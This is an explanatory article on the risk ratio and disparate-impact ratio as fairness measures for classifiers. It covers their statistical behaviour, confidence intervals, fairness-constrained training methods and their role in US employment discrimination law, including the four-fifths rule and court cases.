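# The risk ratio as a fairness criterion for classifiers: what it measures, its place in disparate-impact law, and how it is enforced in training

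## What is the risk ratio of a classifier's decisions?

The risk ratio is the share of one group of people that receives a favourable decision, such as a job, a loan or a university place, divided by the share of another group that does. A ratio of 1 means that both groups receive it equally often, and a ratio of 2 means that the first group receives it twice as often as the second. The measure comes from epidemiology. United States guidelines on employment selection have used a version of it since 1978, and computer scientists now use it both to check a program's decisions and to train programs that keep the ratio within a chosen limit.

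### Scores, decisions and training

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, usually one that a computer has learned from past records. The classifiers discussed here have two classes and either give a benefit or refuse it. One outcome must be better for the person than the other, or there is no disadvantage to measure. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, calls such outcomes polar.

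Most classifiers compute a score, h(x), from the facts about a person, x, and base the decision only on which side of a threshold the score falls. *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) sets the threshold at zero, with the favourable decision above it. Subtracting any other threshold from every score moves it to zero. If an employer adds two points for each year of experience to a test result and uses a cut-off of 70, the score is that total minus 70. An applicant with a test result of 65 and five years' experience scores 5 and is accepted, while one with the same test result and two years' experience scores −1 and is rejected. An applicant who scores 40 gets the same decision as the one who scores 5.

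The two points per year and the 70 are parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. The training records include labels, which are the outcomes the classifier should have predicted, such as whether a past recruit did the job well. A loss function expresses the mismatch between predictions and labels as a single number, which training tries to minimise. The simplest loss is the share of wrong decisions, but minimising it directly is intractable, so Wu and colleagues follow common practice and replace it with a smoother function, called a surrogate.

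An ordinary loss function does not take groups into account. Constrained training considers only parameter settings whose risk ratio is no higher than some limit τ, and selects the one with the lowest loss. If the best unconstrained classifier already meets the limit, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise, the constrained classifier has a higher loss.

### From single decisions to two rates

The risk ratio compares the protected group, s−, whose treatment an analyst is checking, with the non-protected group, s+, which serves as the baseline. We call a group "protected" whether or not any law protects it in the setting under study. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) uses the term in the same loose sense.

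Suppose that 1,500 people apply to an employer and that a classifier decides as follows.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group (s−) | 90 | 410 | 500 | 18% |
| Non-protected group (s+) | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. A second way of writing it matters a good deal once training comes in. An indicator function equals 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it does not. Apply the indicator of "the score is above zero" to each of the 500 protected applicants, and the result is a list of 90 ones and 410 zeros. The average of that list is 90/500, or 0.18. A selection rate is therefore an average of indicators. With $a$ for the protected group's rate, $b$ for the non-protected group's, and $n_-$ and $n_+$ for the sizes of the groups:

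$$a = \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i \in s^-} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) > 0], \qquad b = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in s^+} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) > 0]$$

Wu and colleagues define the risk ratio as b/a. Here it is 0.30/0.18, or about 1.67, so a non-protected applicant is about 1.67 times as likely to get in as a protected one. The inverse, a/b, is called the disparate-impact ratio, after the legal doctrine under which a neutral practice may be unlawful because it has unjustified unequal effects. Here it is 0.18/0.30, or 0.6, so protected applicants get in at 60% of the rate of non-protected applicants.

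The two ratios are reciprocals, so they carry the same information, but a limit on one must be inverted to apply to the other. The four-fifths rule in the American guidelines sets a floor of 0.8 on a/b, which is equivalent to a ceiling of 1/0.8 = 1.25 on b/a. The employer in the example is well above this ceiling. With the non-protected rate fixed at 30%, lowering the risk ratio to 1.25 would require a protected rate of 24%, which means accepting 120 protected applicants instead of 90.

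When a and b are equal, both ratios are 1. Researchers call this condition demographic parity, meaning that the decision is statistically independent of group membership. They more often measure departures from it with the risk difference, b − a, which is zero at parity and 12 percentage points in the example.

### What goes into the measure

The ratio can be computed from each person's group and the decision they received. Žliobaitė classes it among the "absolute" measures of discrimination, which treat everyone as alike in all other respects. If immigrants are accepted less often than natives partly because fewer of them hold a degree, the ratio still includes the whole gap. For that reason, Žliobaitė regards absolute measures mainly as building blocks for conditional ones, which first remove the part of a gap that a legitimate characteristic explains.

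The risk ratio also doesn't depend on the true labels. It stays at 1.67 whether 250 of the 300 successful non-protected applicants turn out to be good at the job or only 25 do. A classifier that accepted applicants at random would have a risk ratio close to 1 but be useless to the employer. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would have the same risk ratio as the labels, which is 1.67 if 30% of the non-protected group and 18% of the protected group are labelled good recruits.

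Other fairness measures depend on labels. Equalised opportunity, for example, compares selection rates only among people whose true label is positive. Whether using labels is an advantage depends on how far one trusts them. Žliobaitė gives the example of a measure that compares prediction errors across groups. If past discrimination has shaped the labels and a model reproduces them exactly, all the errors are zero and the measure detects no problem. The risk ratio would show the gap in selection rates, but it would show the same gap if the labels were sound.

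A risk ratio can also be computed for a classifier that doesn't use group membership. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives an admissions example in which 51% of the men and 48% of the women have a high grade average. A rule that admits everyone with a high average, regardless of sex, has a risk ratio of 51/48, or 1.06. A rule that admits only those with a low average has a risk ratio of 49/52, or 0.94. Whoever computes the ratio still needs to know each person's group.

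### Where the name comes from

The course text *Measures of Risk* explains that in epidemiology a risk ratio, or relative risk, compares the risk of a health event, such as a disease, in one group with the risk in another. The groups usually differ in some "exposure", which for epidemiologists can include inherent characteristics such as age, race and sex. When the event is a classifier's decision instead of a disease, the same ratio measures unequal treatment.

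Statisticians who worked on employment cases had done this by the early 1990s at the latest. In *Employment Discrimination*, Gastwirth (1992) divides the majority's pass rate by the minority's to get b/a, and notes that this is the inverse of the ratio in the American guidelines. Gastwirth took the method from Jerome Cornfield, who had asked whether another trait more common among smokers could account for their higher rate of cancer. Employers often defend themselves with the same kind of argument, that the gap comes from a qualification more common among the majority.

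Cornfield's result sets two conditions that such a factor must meet if it is to explain the whole gap. Suppose that the factor multiplies anyone's chance of acceptance by $R_f$, and that a fraction $f_1$ of the protected group and $f_2$ of the non-protected group possess it. If nothing else separates the groups, the risk ratio will be

$$\frac{b}{a} = \frac{1 + f_2(R_f - 1)}{1 + f_1(R_f - 1)}$$

The right-hand side is largest, and equals $R_f$, when everyone in the non-protected group has the factor and nobody in the protected group does. So $R_f$ must be at least as large as the observed ratio. The factor must also be at least that many times as common in the non-protected group as in the protected group. This is because the fraction would equal $f_2/f_1$ without the two 1s, and adding 1 to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 brings it closer to 1. For the employer in the example,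 both minimums are 1.67, so a certificate that makes an applicant only 1.5 times as likely to be selected cannot account for the gap, however unevenly the two groups hold it.

In computer science, these ratios go back to *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009). The paper introduced a set of discrimination measures, all computed from a two-by-two table like the one above, with the denial of credit as the example decision. Later authors cite it for different ratios. Žliobaitė credits it with a/b, under the name "slift" (Žliobaitė's own term is "impact ratio"). Wu and colleagues cite it, together with Romei and Ruggieri's survey, when they introduce the risk ratio as b/a.

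The survey by Romei and Ruggieri, however, defines the risk ratio as the protected group's refusal rate divided by the non-protected group's, which in the example is 0.82/0.70, or 1.17. This is closer to the medical usage, since people speak of the risk of a refusal as they do of the risk of a disease. Romei and Ruggieri call the ratio of acceptance rates the "relative chance", which is 0.6 here. They also call it the "selection rate", although most writers on employment use that phrase for the rate of a single group. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, use the same definitions and associate the refusal ratio with the EU Court of Justice and the acceptance ratio with American law.

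### Refusals, acceptances and which rate goes on top

Swapping the groups in a risk ratio only inverts it, but switching from acceptances to refusals changes what it measures. The acceptance and refusal ratios are not reciprocals, and neither can be calculated from the other without also knowing the rates. Cummings, in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*, contrasts this with the odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of an outcome by the other's and becomes its reciprocal when the outcome is reversed. In the example, the non-protected group's odds of acceptance are 300 to 700 and the protected group's are 90 to 410, so the odds ratio is 1.95. For refusals, it is the reciprocal, 0.51.

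The same group always comes out worse off whether the risk ratio is computed from acceptances or refusals, as Pedreschi and colleagues note in their 2012 paper, but the size of the disparity can differ greatly. Gastwirth reports a case, *Council 31 v. Ward*, in which an employer cut its workforce and dismissed 130 of 1,512 Black employees (8.6%) and 87 of 2,900 white employees (3%). The plaintiffs cited the dismissal rate, which was almost three times as high for Black employees. The defendants cited the retention rate, for which the ratio of Black to white employees was 0.94, well above four-fifths.

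The 2012 paper also shows how much the choice can matter in a search for discrimination. It searched 1,000 records from a German credit dataset for contexts, such as loans for new cars, in which a protected group fared worse than others. It ranked the contexts by each measure and kept the top 1,000 from each ranking. The refusal-ratio list overlapped less with the acceptance-ratio list than with the lists for the odds ratio or the risk difference. The acceptance-ratio list left out a context in which the protected group's refusal rate was 7.8 times the other group's, even though a refusal ratio of 2.1 was enough to make the refusal-ratio list.

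The names in use, with their values for the employer's 1,500 applicants, are these:

| Ratio | Value | Name and user |
|---|---|---|
| b/a (acceptances, non-protected on top) | 1.67 | "risk ratio" in Wu and colleagues; R in Gastwirth |
| a/b (acceptances, protected on top) | 0.60 | "impact ratio" in Žliobaitė; "relative chance" or "selection rate" in Romei and Ruggieri |
| (1 − a)/(1 − b) (refusals, protected on top) | 1.17 | "risk ratio" in Romei and Ruggieri |
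| a divided by the rate for all applicants, 26% | 0.69 | "extended chance" in Romei and Ruggieri |

From here on, "risk ratio" means b/a, as in Wu and colleagues, so values above 1 mean that the protected group gets the favourable decision less often. For any other paper, or a software function whose documentation gives only a name, it is safest to check the definition by applying it to a small table with known rates. For the table above, a result of 0.6 or 1.67 shows which rate is the numerator, and 1.17 means that the ratio compares refusal rates.

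## How does the ratio behave at different selection rates and in small samples?

Very different pairs of selection rates can have the same ratio. Suppose one employer accepts 4% of protected applicants and 5% of non-protected ones, while another accepts 72% and 90%. Both have a disparate-impact ratio of 0.8 and so just meet the four-fifths rule, but the gap between the groups is 1 percentage point at the first employer and 18 at the second.

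| | Selective employer | Unselective employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, a and b | 4% and 5% | 72% and 90% |
| Disparate-impact ratio, a/b | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Risk difference, b − a | 1 point | 18 points |
| Refusal rates | 96% and 95% | 28% and 10% |
| Refusal ratio | 1.01 | 2.80 |
| Odds ratio, non-protected on top | 1.26 | 3.50 |

At the selective employer, refusal rates of 96% and 95% are nearly equal, but at the unselective employer a protected applicant is 2.8 times as likely as a non-protected one to be refused. The odds ratio equals the risk ratio multiplied by the refusal ratio, so it reflects differences in both acceptances and refusals. It stays close to the risk ratio when acceptances are rare and rises well above it when refusals are rare.

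High selection rates also limit how large the risk ratio can be. Because b cannot exceed 100%, b/a cannot exceed 1/a, so a classifier that accepts at least 80% of the protected group meets the four-fifths rule regardless of its selection rate for everyone else. A lender could approve every non-protected applicant, refuse 18% of protected applicants, and still have a disparate-impact ratio of 0.82.

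### Ratio or difference?

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how the two comparisons are related. On the ratio scale, they measure unfairness as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger. When the protected group has the lower rate, this is the risk difference divided by the non-protected rate:

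$$1 - \frac{a}{b} = \frac{b - a}{b}$$

If a and b are the selection rates for protected and non-protected applicants, one minus the disparate-impact ratio a/b equals the difference b − a divided by b. For the employer with rates of 18% and 30%, this is 0.12/0.30, or 0.4. Since b is at most 1, dividing by it never makes the difference smaller, so requiring a/b to be at least 0.8 keeps the difference to 20 points or less at any selection rate. Limiting the difference doesn't guarantee a minimum ratio. If an employer accepts 5% of non-protected applicants and no protected ones, the difference is only 5 points, but the ratio is 0.

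How closely the difference between two selection rates determines their ratio depends on where the rates lie. If the lower rate a and the higher rate b are both between l and u and differ by d, then 1 − a/b can be anywhere from d/u to d/(l + d). For rates between 1% and 41%, a 5-point difference could mean a disparate-impact ratio (a/b) anywhere from 0.17 to 0.88. For rates between 85% and 94%, the same difference could only mean a ratio from 0.944 to 0.947, so the choice of measure hardly matters.

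Yeh and colleagues ran their experiments on COMPAS, a set of criminal records labelled by whether the person reoffended, and LIAR, a set of political statements labelled true or false. They randomly drew 1.5 million logistic regression models, which score each case by a weighted sum of its features, and compared their error rates and accuracy across race or party. Removing group membership from the inputs kept the differences in error rates small, but unfairness on the ratio scale still ranged from 0 to 1. So a model can meet a limit on the difference without being trained for fairness, even when one group's error rate is many times the other's.

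They also trained models to be fair on each scale. Adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss gave nearly the same results on both scales. They then tried a Seldonian algorithm, which tests a constraint on held-out data before returning a model. On COMPAS, the models trained under a limit on the difference in false negative rates varied widely in their ratios, while those trained under a limit on the ratio did not. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a specific reason to prefer the difference. They had asked five teams why they used the difference in training, and all five said that earlier papers had used it.

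The algebra holds for any two numbers between 0 and 1, so it applies to selection rates, although the experiments did not include them. One argument for the ratio is that training pushes error rates towards zero, where even a tiny difference can mean a large ratio. Training doesn't generally push selection rates towards zero, so for them the argument's strength depends on how low the rates are. It is strong for a scholarship with few places and weak for a loan that most applicants get.

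An advantage of the difference in selection rates is that multiplying it by the number of protected applicants gives the shortfall in acceptances. With 500 protected applicants each, the selective employer in the table is 5 acceptances short of parity and the unselective one is 90 short. The difference is also the same size for refusals as for acceptances, so an employer can't make the disparity look smaller by choosing which to report. Yeh and colleagues say there may be reason to depart from their advice if a law sets its limit on the difference, or if one form of the constraint is easier to optimise than the other.

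Neither measure shows whether a gap closed because one group gained or because another lost. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports tests of an adjustment that sets separate decision thresholds for each group. In two lending datasets, the ratios moved towards parity because the adjusted models predicted default more often for every group. Someone who saw only the ratios would have thought this an improvement, so it makes sense to publish both selection rates with any ratio.

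### Groups with no acceptances, and more than two groups

If a classifier accepts nobody from the protected group, a/b is 0 and b/a is undefined. If it accepts nobody at all, both ratios are 0/0. Yeh and colleagues count two zero rates as equal. This agrees with demographic parity, but it also gives a perfect result to a classifier that refuses everyone, as the risk difference does. Zeros can also easily arise by chance in small samples. A classifier that accepts 18% of protected applicants in the long run has a 37% chance of accepting none of the next five.

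With more than two groups, the ratio requires a choice of which rates to compare. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) avoids this choice by defining disparate impact only for two groups. The American guidelines, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), compare the rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) divides the lowest rate by the highest, which gives a single number for any number of groups. Its method also allows overlapping groups, such as women and Black applicants, by setting a separate limit for each attribute.

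Comparing every pair of groups gives the same pass-or-fail result as comparing each group with the highest-rate group, because no pair can have a lower ratio than the lowest rate divided by the highest. If three groups have rates of 18%, 24% and 30%, the lowest ratio is 0.6 under both methods (18% against 30%). Comparing all pairs also shows that 18% against 24% is 0.75, below four-fifths, which a comparison with the top group alone leaves out.

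Comparing each group with a fixed reference group can give a different result from comparing the lowest rate with the highest. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* compares each racial group in Folktables, a collection of US census survey records, with White respondents. Under one type of model, five groups had ratios below 0.8, and post-processing raised four of them above it. The ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.83 for Black respondents and from 0.72 to 1.03 for Pacific Islanders. Since Pacific Islanders ended with a higher rate than White respondents, the ratio of Black respondents' rate to Pacific Islanders' rate is only about 0.81. The fifth group stayed below 0.8, so the model would still fail a test of the lowest rate against the highest.

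### Sampling error

The running example records all 1,500 decisions, so the ratio of 0.6 is exact for them. It is only an estimate of how the classifier would treat other applicants from the same population, because another 1,500 people would produce slightly different rates and a different ratio.

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty starts from the logarithm of the ratio. A rate a measured on $n_-$ people has a variance of $a(1-a)/n_-$. Taking the logarithm divides the standard deviation by roughly a, and so divides the variance by a². The logarithm of a/b is the difference between two logarithms, and because the groups consist of different people, the variances add up. The standard error is therefore

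$$\text{SE}\left(\ln \frac{a}{b}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{n_- a} + \frac{1-b}{n_+ b}}$$

In the example, the standard error is √(0.82/90 + 0.70/300), or 0.107. A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that it contains the true value in about 95% of samples. Here it extends 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.6, which converts back from logarithms to an interval of about 0.49 to 0.74 for the ratio. The whole interval is below 0.8, so chance is a poor explanation for why the employer fell short of four-fifths.

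Suppose instead that the employer had a tenth as many applicants and accepted 9 of 50 protected and 30 of 100 non-protected ones. The ratio is still 0.6, but the confidence interval now runs from about 0.31 to 1.16. The same result could come from a classifier that selects protected applicants at a third of the other group's rate or from one that slightly favours them. Courts weigh significance tests in discrimination cases because of this uncertainty.

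The denominators $n_- a$ and $n_+ b$ are the numbers of people accepted in each group. At low selection rates, where the case for using the ratio is strongest, these numbers are small and the ratio is unstable even with a fairly large number of applicants. With 500 protected and 1,000 non-protected applicants, selection rates of 4% and 5% give a ratio of 0.8 with an interval of 0.48 to 1.33, while rates of 72% and 90% give the same ratio with an interval of only 0.75 to 0.85. The risk difference is instead less precise at the high rates, with a margin of about 4 points either way, compared with about 2 at the low rates.

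*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) derives a large-sample interval for the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The two intervals nearly agree in large samples, but for the employer with 150 applicants, the paper's formula gives 0.20 to 0.998, which just excludes 1, the value for equal selection rates. Inverting the ratio to 1.67 and applying the same method gives 0.56 to 2.77, which easily includes 1. The logarithmic interval leads to the same conclusion whichever group's rate is in the numerator.

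Besse and colleagues show that a confidence interval can change how a ratio is interpreted, using familiar datasets. In the German Credit data, the ratio by national origin is 0.77, which looks like a breach of the four-fifths rule, but the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87 and so includes values that would comply. In Adult, a set of census records covering about 30,000 people in their version, the proportion of women earning over $50,000 is 0.36 times that of men, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.39. A logistic regression they trained to predict these incomes had a ratio of 0.25 with sex among the inputs and 0.27 without it, a difference well within the sampling error.

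They conclude from the German Credit interval that the data do not demonstrate discrimination. But a true ratio of 0.70 would fit the data as well as one of 0.85, so they do not demonstrate compliance either. A small sample favors the side that doesn't have the burden of proof. Having few records helps the bank if a critic must show that the ratio is below 0.8, but hurts it if the bank must show that the ratio is above 0.8, as in the formal test set up by Besse and colleagues. Near the threshold, either side needs a lot of data. With selection rates of 22.5% and 30%, a ratio of 0.75, it would take about 5,300 applicants in each group to bring the top of the interval down to 0.8.

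*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) mentions resampling as an alternative to the large-sample formula. An analyst draws 1,500 applicants at random from the original 1,500, allowing repeats, and computes the ratio, then repeats this thousands of times to see how much the ratio varies. None of these methods works when the protected group has no acceptances. The logarithmic formula then divides by zero, while Besse and colleagues' formula and resampling both give a zero-width interval at zero.

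Sampling error is a bigger problem with several small groups, because the ratio divides the lowest rate by the highest and so picks out the most extreme results. A classifier that accepts everyone with the same 30% probability will still fail the four-fifths rule about 30% of the time with two groups of 100 people, and about 70% of the time with four. The Folktables test included 33 Pacific Islanders. If about 30% of them had the favourable prediction, the sampling error in their rate alone would make any value from 0.6 to 1.7 times the measured ratio plausible.

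### From training data to new data

A constraint in training limits the ratio on the training records, but an employer wants the limit to hold for future applicants. When the constraint affects the outcome of training, the best classifier is usually at the limit, since going further would raise the loss. Suppose training raises the protected group's rate in the example to 24%, for a ratio of exactly 0.8. Even if 0.8 were an unbiased estimate, the true ratio would be about as likely to be below it as above it.

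In practice the estimate is biased. Training compares a great many parameter settings, and some whose true ratio is 0.75 will reach 0.8 on these particular records by luck. If they also have a lower loss than the settings that really comply, training will select one of them. The more flexible the model, the more such settings there are. (Methods that train on small batches of records face still noisier ratios at each step.)

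The simplest check is to measure the ratio on records not used in training. This measurement also has sampling error, so the ratio must exceed the limit by a margin. If the classifier accepts 300 of 1,000 non-protected applicants in the held-out data, accepting 120 of 500 protected applicants would give a ratio of 0.8, but it would have to accept 139 for the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound to reach 0.8.

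*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) builds such a margin into the choice of classifier. Its method is designed to produce a classifier whose true unfairness is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, for any distribution of applicants and without assuming a very large sample. The method takes any trained model and shifts its decision boundary to reduce the gap between groups. It uses separate calibration records to find the smallest shift that brings the measured gap down to α minus a margin. Because calibration adjusts only one number, the size of the shift, a single margin can cover every possible shift at once.

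The guarantee covers differences in selection rates, not ratios. For demographic parity, it limits the absolute risk difference between two groups or, with more groups, the largest gap between any group's rate and the overall rate. Converting a limit on the difference into a limit on the ratio requires a lower bound on the non-protected group's selection rate. If that rate is at least 30%, a guaranteed difference of 6 points or less implies a disparate-impact ratio of at least 0.8. If it could be as low as 5%, the difference would have to be 1 point or less to guarantee the same ratio.

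The margin in the theorem is also too large for ordinary use. With calibration groups of 500 and 1,000 and δ at 5%, the margin is about 14, although a difference between two rates can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 5 percentage points would take about 57 million people in each group. Hou and Zhang's point is that the margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, whatever the distribution, and they say they were not looking for the tightest margin.

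Their experiments used a much smaller margin. On the Adult dataset, with 16,000 calibration records, they limited the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates among people with a positive true label. For a target of 0.04, the gap on test data averaged 0.028 over 100 runs, but its 95th percentile was 0.059, so the method missed its stated target. Some of the excess may be sampling error in the test data. Two competing methods did worse, with 95th percentiles of 0.083 and 0.116.

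*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) gives a newer high-probability bound for models that predict a number instead of a class. It limits how far each group's share of scores below a chosen threshold can be from a target share. This too is a bound on differences, but because the target fixes the approximate level of the rates, it also implies a bound on their ratio. For example, if scores below the threshold lead to refusal, the target refusal rate is 70%, and every group is within 2 percentage points of it, then all acceptance rates lie between 28% and 32%, and the disparate-impact ratio is at least 28/32, or 0.875.

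Seldonian algorithms can give a guarantee for the ratio directly. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas and colleagues, 2019) proposed the general framework. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, from the developers of a software toolkit based on the framework, applies it to the 1,000 people in the German Credit data. The algorithm uses 40% of the records to choose a model and the other 60% to test whether the ratio between men and women is at least 0.9, with 95% confidence. If the model fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a classifier. The ratio here compares predictions of high credit risk, the unfavourable outcome. The guarantee is approximate because the test relies on Student's t distribution.

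Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* compares the method with Fairlearn, a widely used fairness library, at predicting students' grades from entrance examinations. The ratio between men and women had to be at least 0.8. The Seldonian algorithm needed the most data before it returned a model, but the models it returned always met this requirement. Fairlearn's models were accurate with almost any amount of data but were likely to violate the requirement at most sample sizes. The Seldonian developers ran these tests themselves, with 50 trials at each sample size, but the result is to be expected because only their method checks its models on held-out data.

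All these guarantees assume that new applicants come from the same population as the old ones, as Seldonian ML's *Example* on facial recognition states. Suppose a classifier accepts 40% of protected applicants with experience and 10% of those without. If half of the protected applicants have experience, their overall acceptance rate is 25%. With a non-protected rate of 30%, the ratio is 0.83. If a recruitment drive brings in more beginners and the experienced share falls to 20%, the protected rate drops to 16% and the ratio to 0.53, even though the classifier has not changed and there is no sampling error.

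Giguere and colleagues' method, Shifty, extends the Seldonian approach to cases where the proportions of demographic groups change. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the developer supplies the new proportions, or a range for each, and the algorithm returns a model only if it passes a test adjusted for them. In a comparison in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), Shifty reached low unfairness in every setting, but its accuracy stayed close to 50% on COMPAS and was up to 30 points below that of a model trained without constraints on Adult.

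## What does disparate-impact law do with the ratio?

In American employment law, a low disparate-impact ratio is evidence that may require an employer to justify how it selects people, but it does not settle whether the selection was unlawful. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it, and rejected applicants can also sue under it.

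### Griggs and the three steps of a case

The 1964 text of Title VII did not mention disparate impact. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants more often than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that intent was not needed. Title VII prohibits a practice that excludes Black applicants if the employer can't show that it relates to job performance.

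According to a footnote in the decision, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, which gives a disparate-impact ratio of 0.35. It also cites another case, in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's, which gives a ratio of 0.10. The Court compared the percentages but did not calculate a ratio or set a limit.

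In 1989, *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* made disparate-impact cases harder to win. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Supreme Court ruled that these percentages were not enough to start a case, and that the workers had to identify the particular practice behind the disparity. It also ruled that the employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, while the workers had to persuade the court. Congress overrode the ruling on the burden of persuasion in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sets out the three steps that a case has followed since then.

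First, the plaintiff must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. According to an EEOC document, plaintiffs generally do this with statistical comparisons, and the employer can criticise their analysis or offer different statistics. The ratio is used at this step. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute lets the court treat the whole process as one practice, which could matter for a classifier that combines hundreds of facts into a single score.

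Second, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The ratio can't help prove this, because it doesn't depend on how well the accepted applicants do the job. The employer in the running example would want evidence that applicants with higher scores do the job better.

Evidence that a classifier ranks applicants well may not justify where the employer set the threshold. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* concerns an entry-level test whose cut-off score had a disparate impact on women. The appeals court had required the employer, a Pennsylvania transit authority, to show that the cut-off measured the minimum qualifications for the job.

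Third, if the employer proves its defence, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. An example would be a classifier that finds equally good recruits but accepts 120 protected applicants instead of 90. Comparing the two classifiers requires some measure of impact, but the alternative's ratio doesn't have to reach 0.8 or any other fixed level.

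An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can therefore win if its classifier predicts performance well and nobody can identify a better one. Even at a ratio of 0.85, the employer can lose if the court accepts the gap as a disparate impact and the employer cannot justify the classifier.

### The four-fifths rule in the 1978 guidelines

Four federal bodies, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines treat a procedure that has an "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually with a study showing that it is related to the job. They do not cover age or disability.

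Employers can use the four-fifths rule to judge when the agencies are likely to see an adverse impact. Under the official text, in the EEOC (2024) chapter of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agencies compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. They "generally" regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths that way. In the running example, the protected group's rate of 18% is below the 24% threshold, so the agencies would generally count it as evidence of adverse impact. The text does not cover a rate of exactly 24%.

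The same paragraph lists exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment programme has made the group's applicants atypical.

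The exception for small numbers is necessary because one decision can change the result. If an employer accepts 6 of 20 non-protected applicants and 2 of 10 protected ones, the ratio is 0.67. Accepting one more protected applicant would raise it to 1. In such cases the agencies may look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere. If an employer has kept no records and a group makes up a smaller share of its workforce than of the labour market, the agencies may infer an adverse impact from the missing records.

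Under the guidelines, the agencies look first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process. If that shows no adverse impact, they will not usually examine the separate stages. A classifier that screens out many protected applicants could therefore go unexamined if interviewers later favoured the protected applicants who remained.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a favourable final ratio is not a defence to a disparity at an earlier stage. In that case, 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, a final ratio of 1.7, but the Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the test to sue over it. When a classifier is the first stage of a selection process, the ratio is worth calculating both after that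 stage and at the end.

### Significance tests in court

To judge whether a gap could easily have arisen by chance, courts use significance tests. Such a test starts by assuming that both groups had the same probability of selection. It then asks how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur. One common version divides the gap by its standard deviation under that assumption:

$$z = \frac{b - a}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_-} + \frac{1}{n_+}\right)}}$$

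Here $p$ is the selection rate for all applicants together, which is 26% in the running example. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court said that a social scientist would doubt that chance explained a difference of more than two or three standard deviations. The usual 5% significance level corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations.

| | Protected accepted | Non-protected accepted | a/b | z |
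|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 90 of 500 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| An employer a tenth the size | 9 of 50 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| A very large employer | 4,500 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 |

The four-fifths rule flags the first two employers, and the significance test flags the first and third. The test has little power to detect even a large disparity at the small employer. At the very large employer, it almost rules out chance as the cause of the gap, but a court might still ask whether a gap of 5 percentage points matters in practice.

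*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, by Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen, reports that courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule. A ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. No single test has replaced the rule. Courts often see the chi-squared test, which for two groups is equivalent to the formula above, and Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly instead of using a large-sample approximation.

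The chi-squared test and Fisher's test can disagree. If an employer accepts 1 of 10 protected applicants and 6 of 10 non-protected ones, the chi-squared test without the correction some statisticians apply to small samples gives a probability of 1.9%, which is significant at the 5% level. Fisher's test gives 5.7%, which is not significant. A court then has to decide which test suits the facts.

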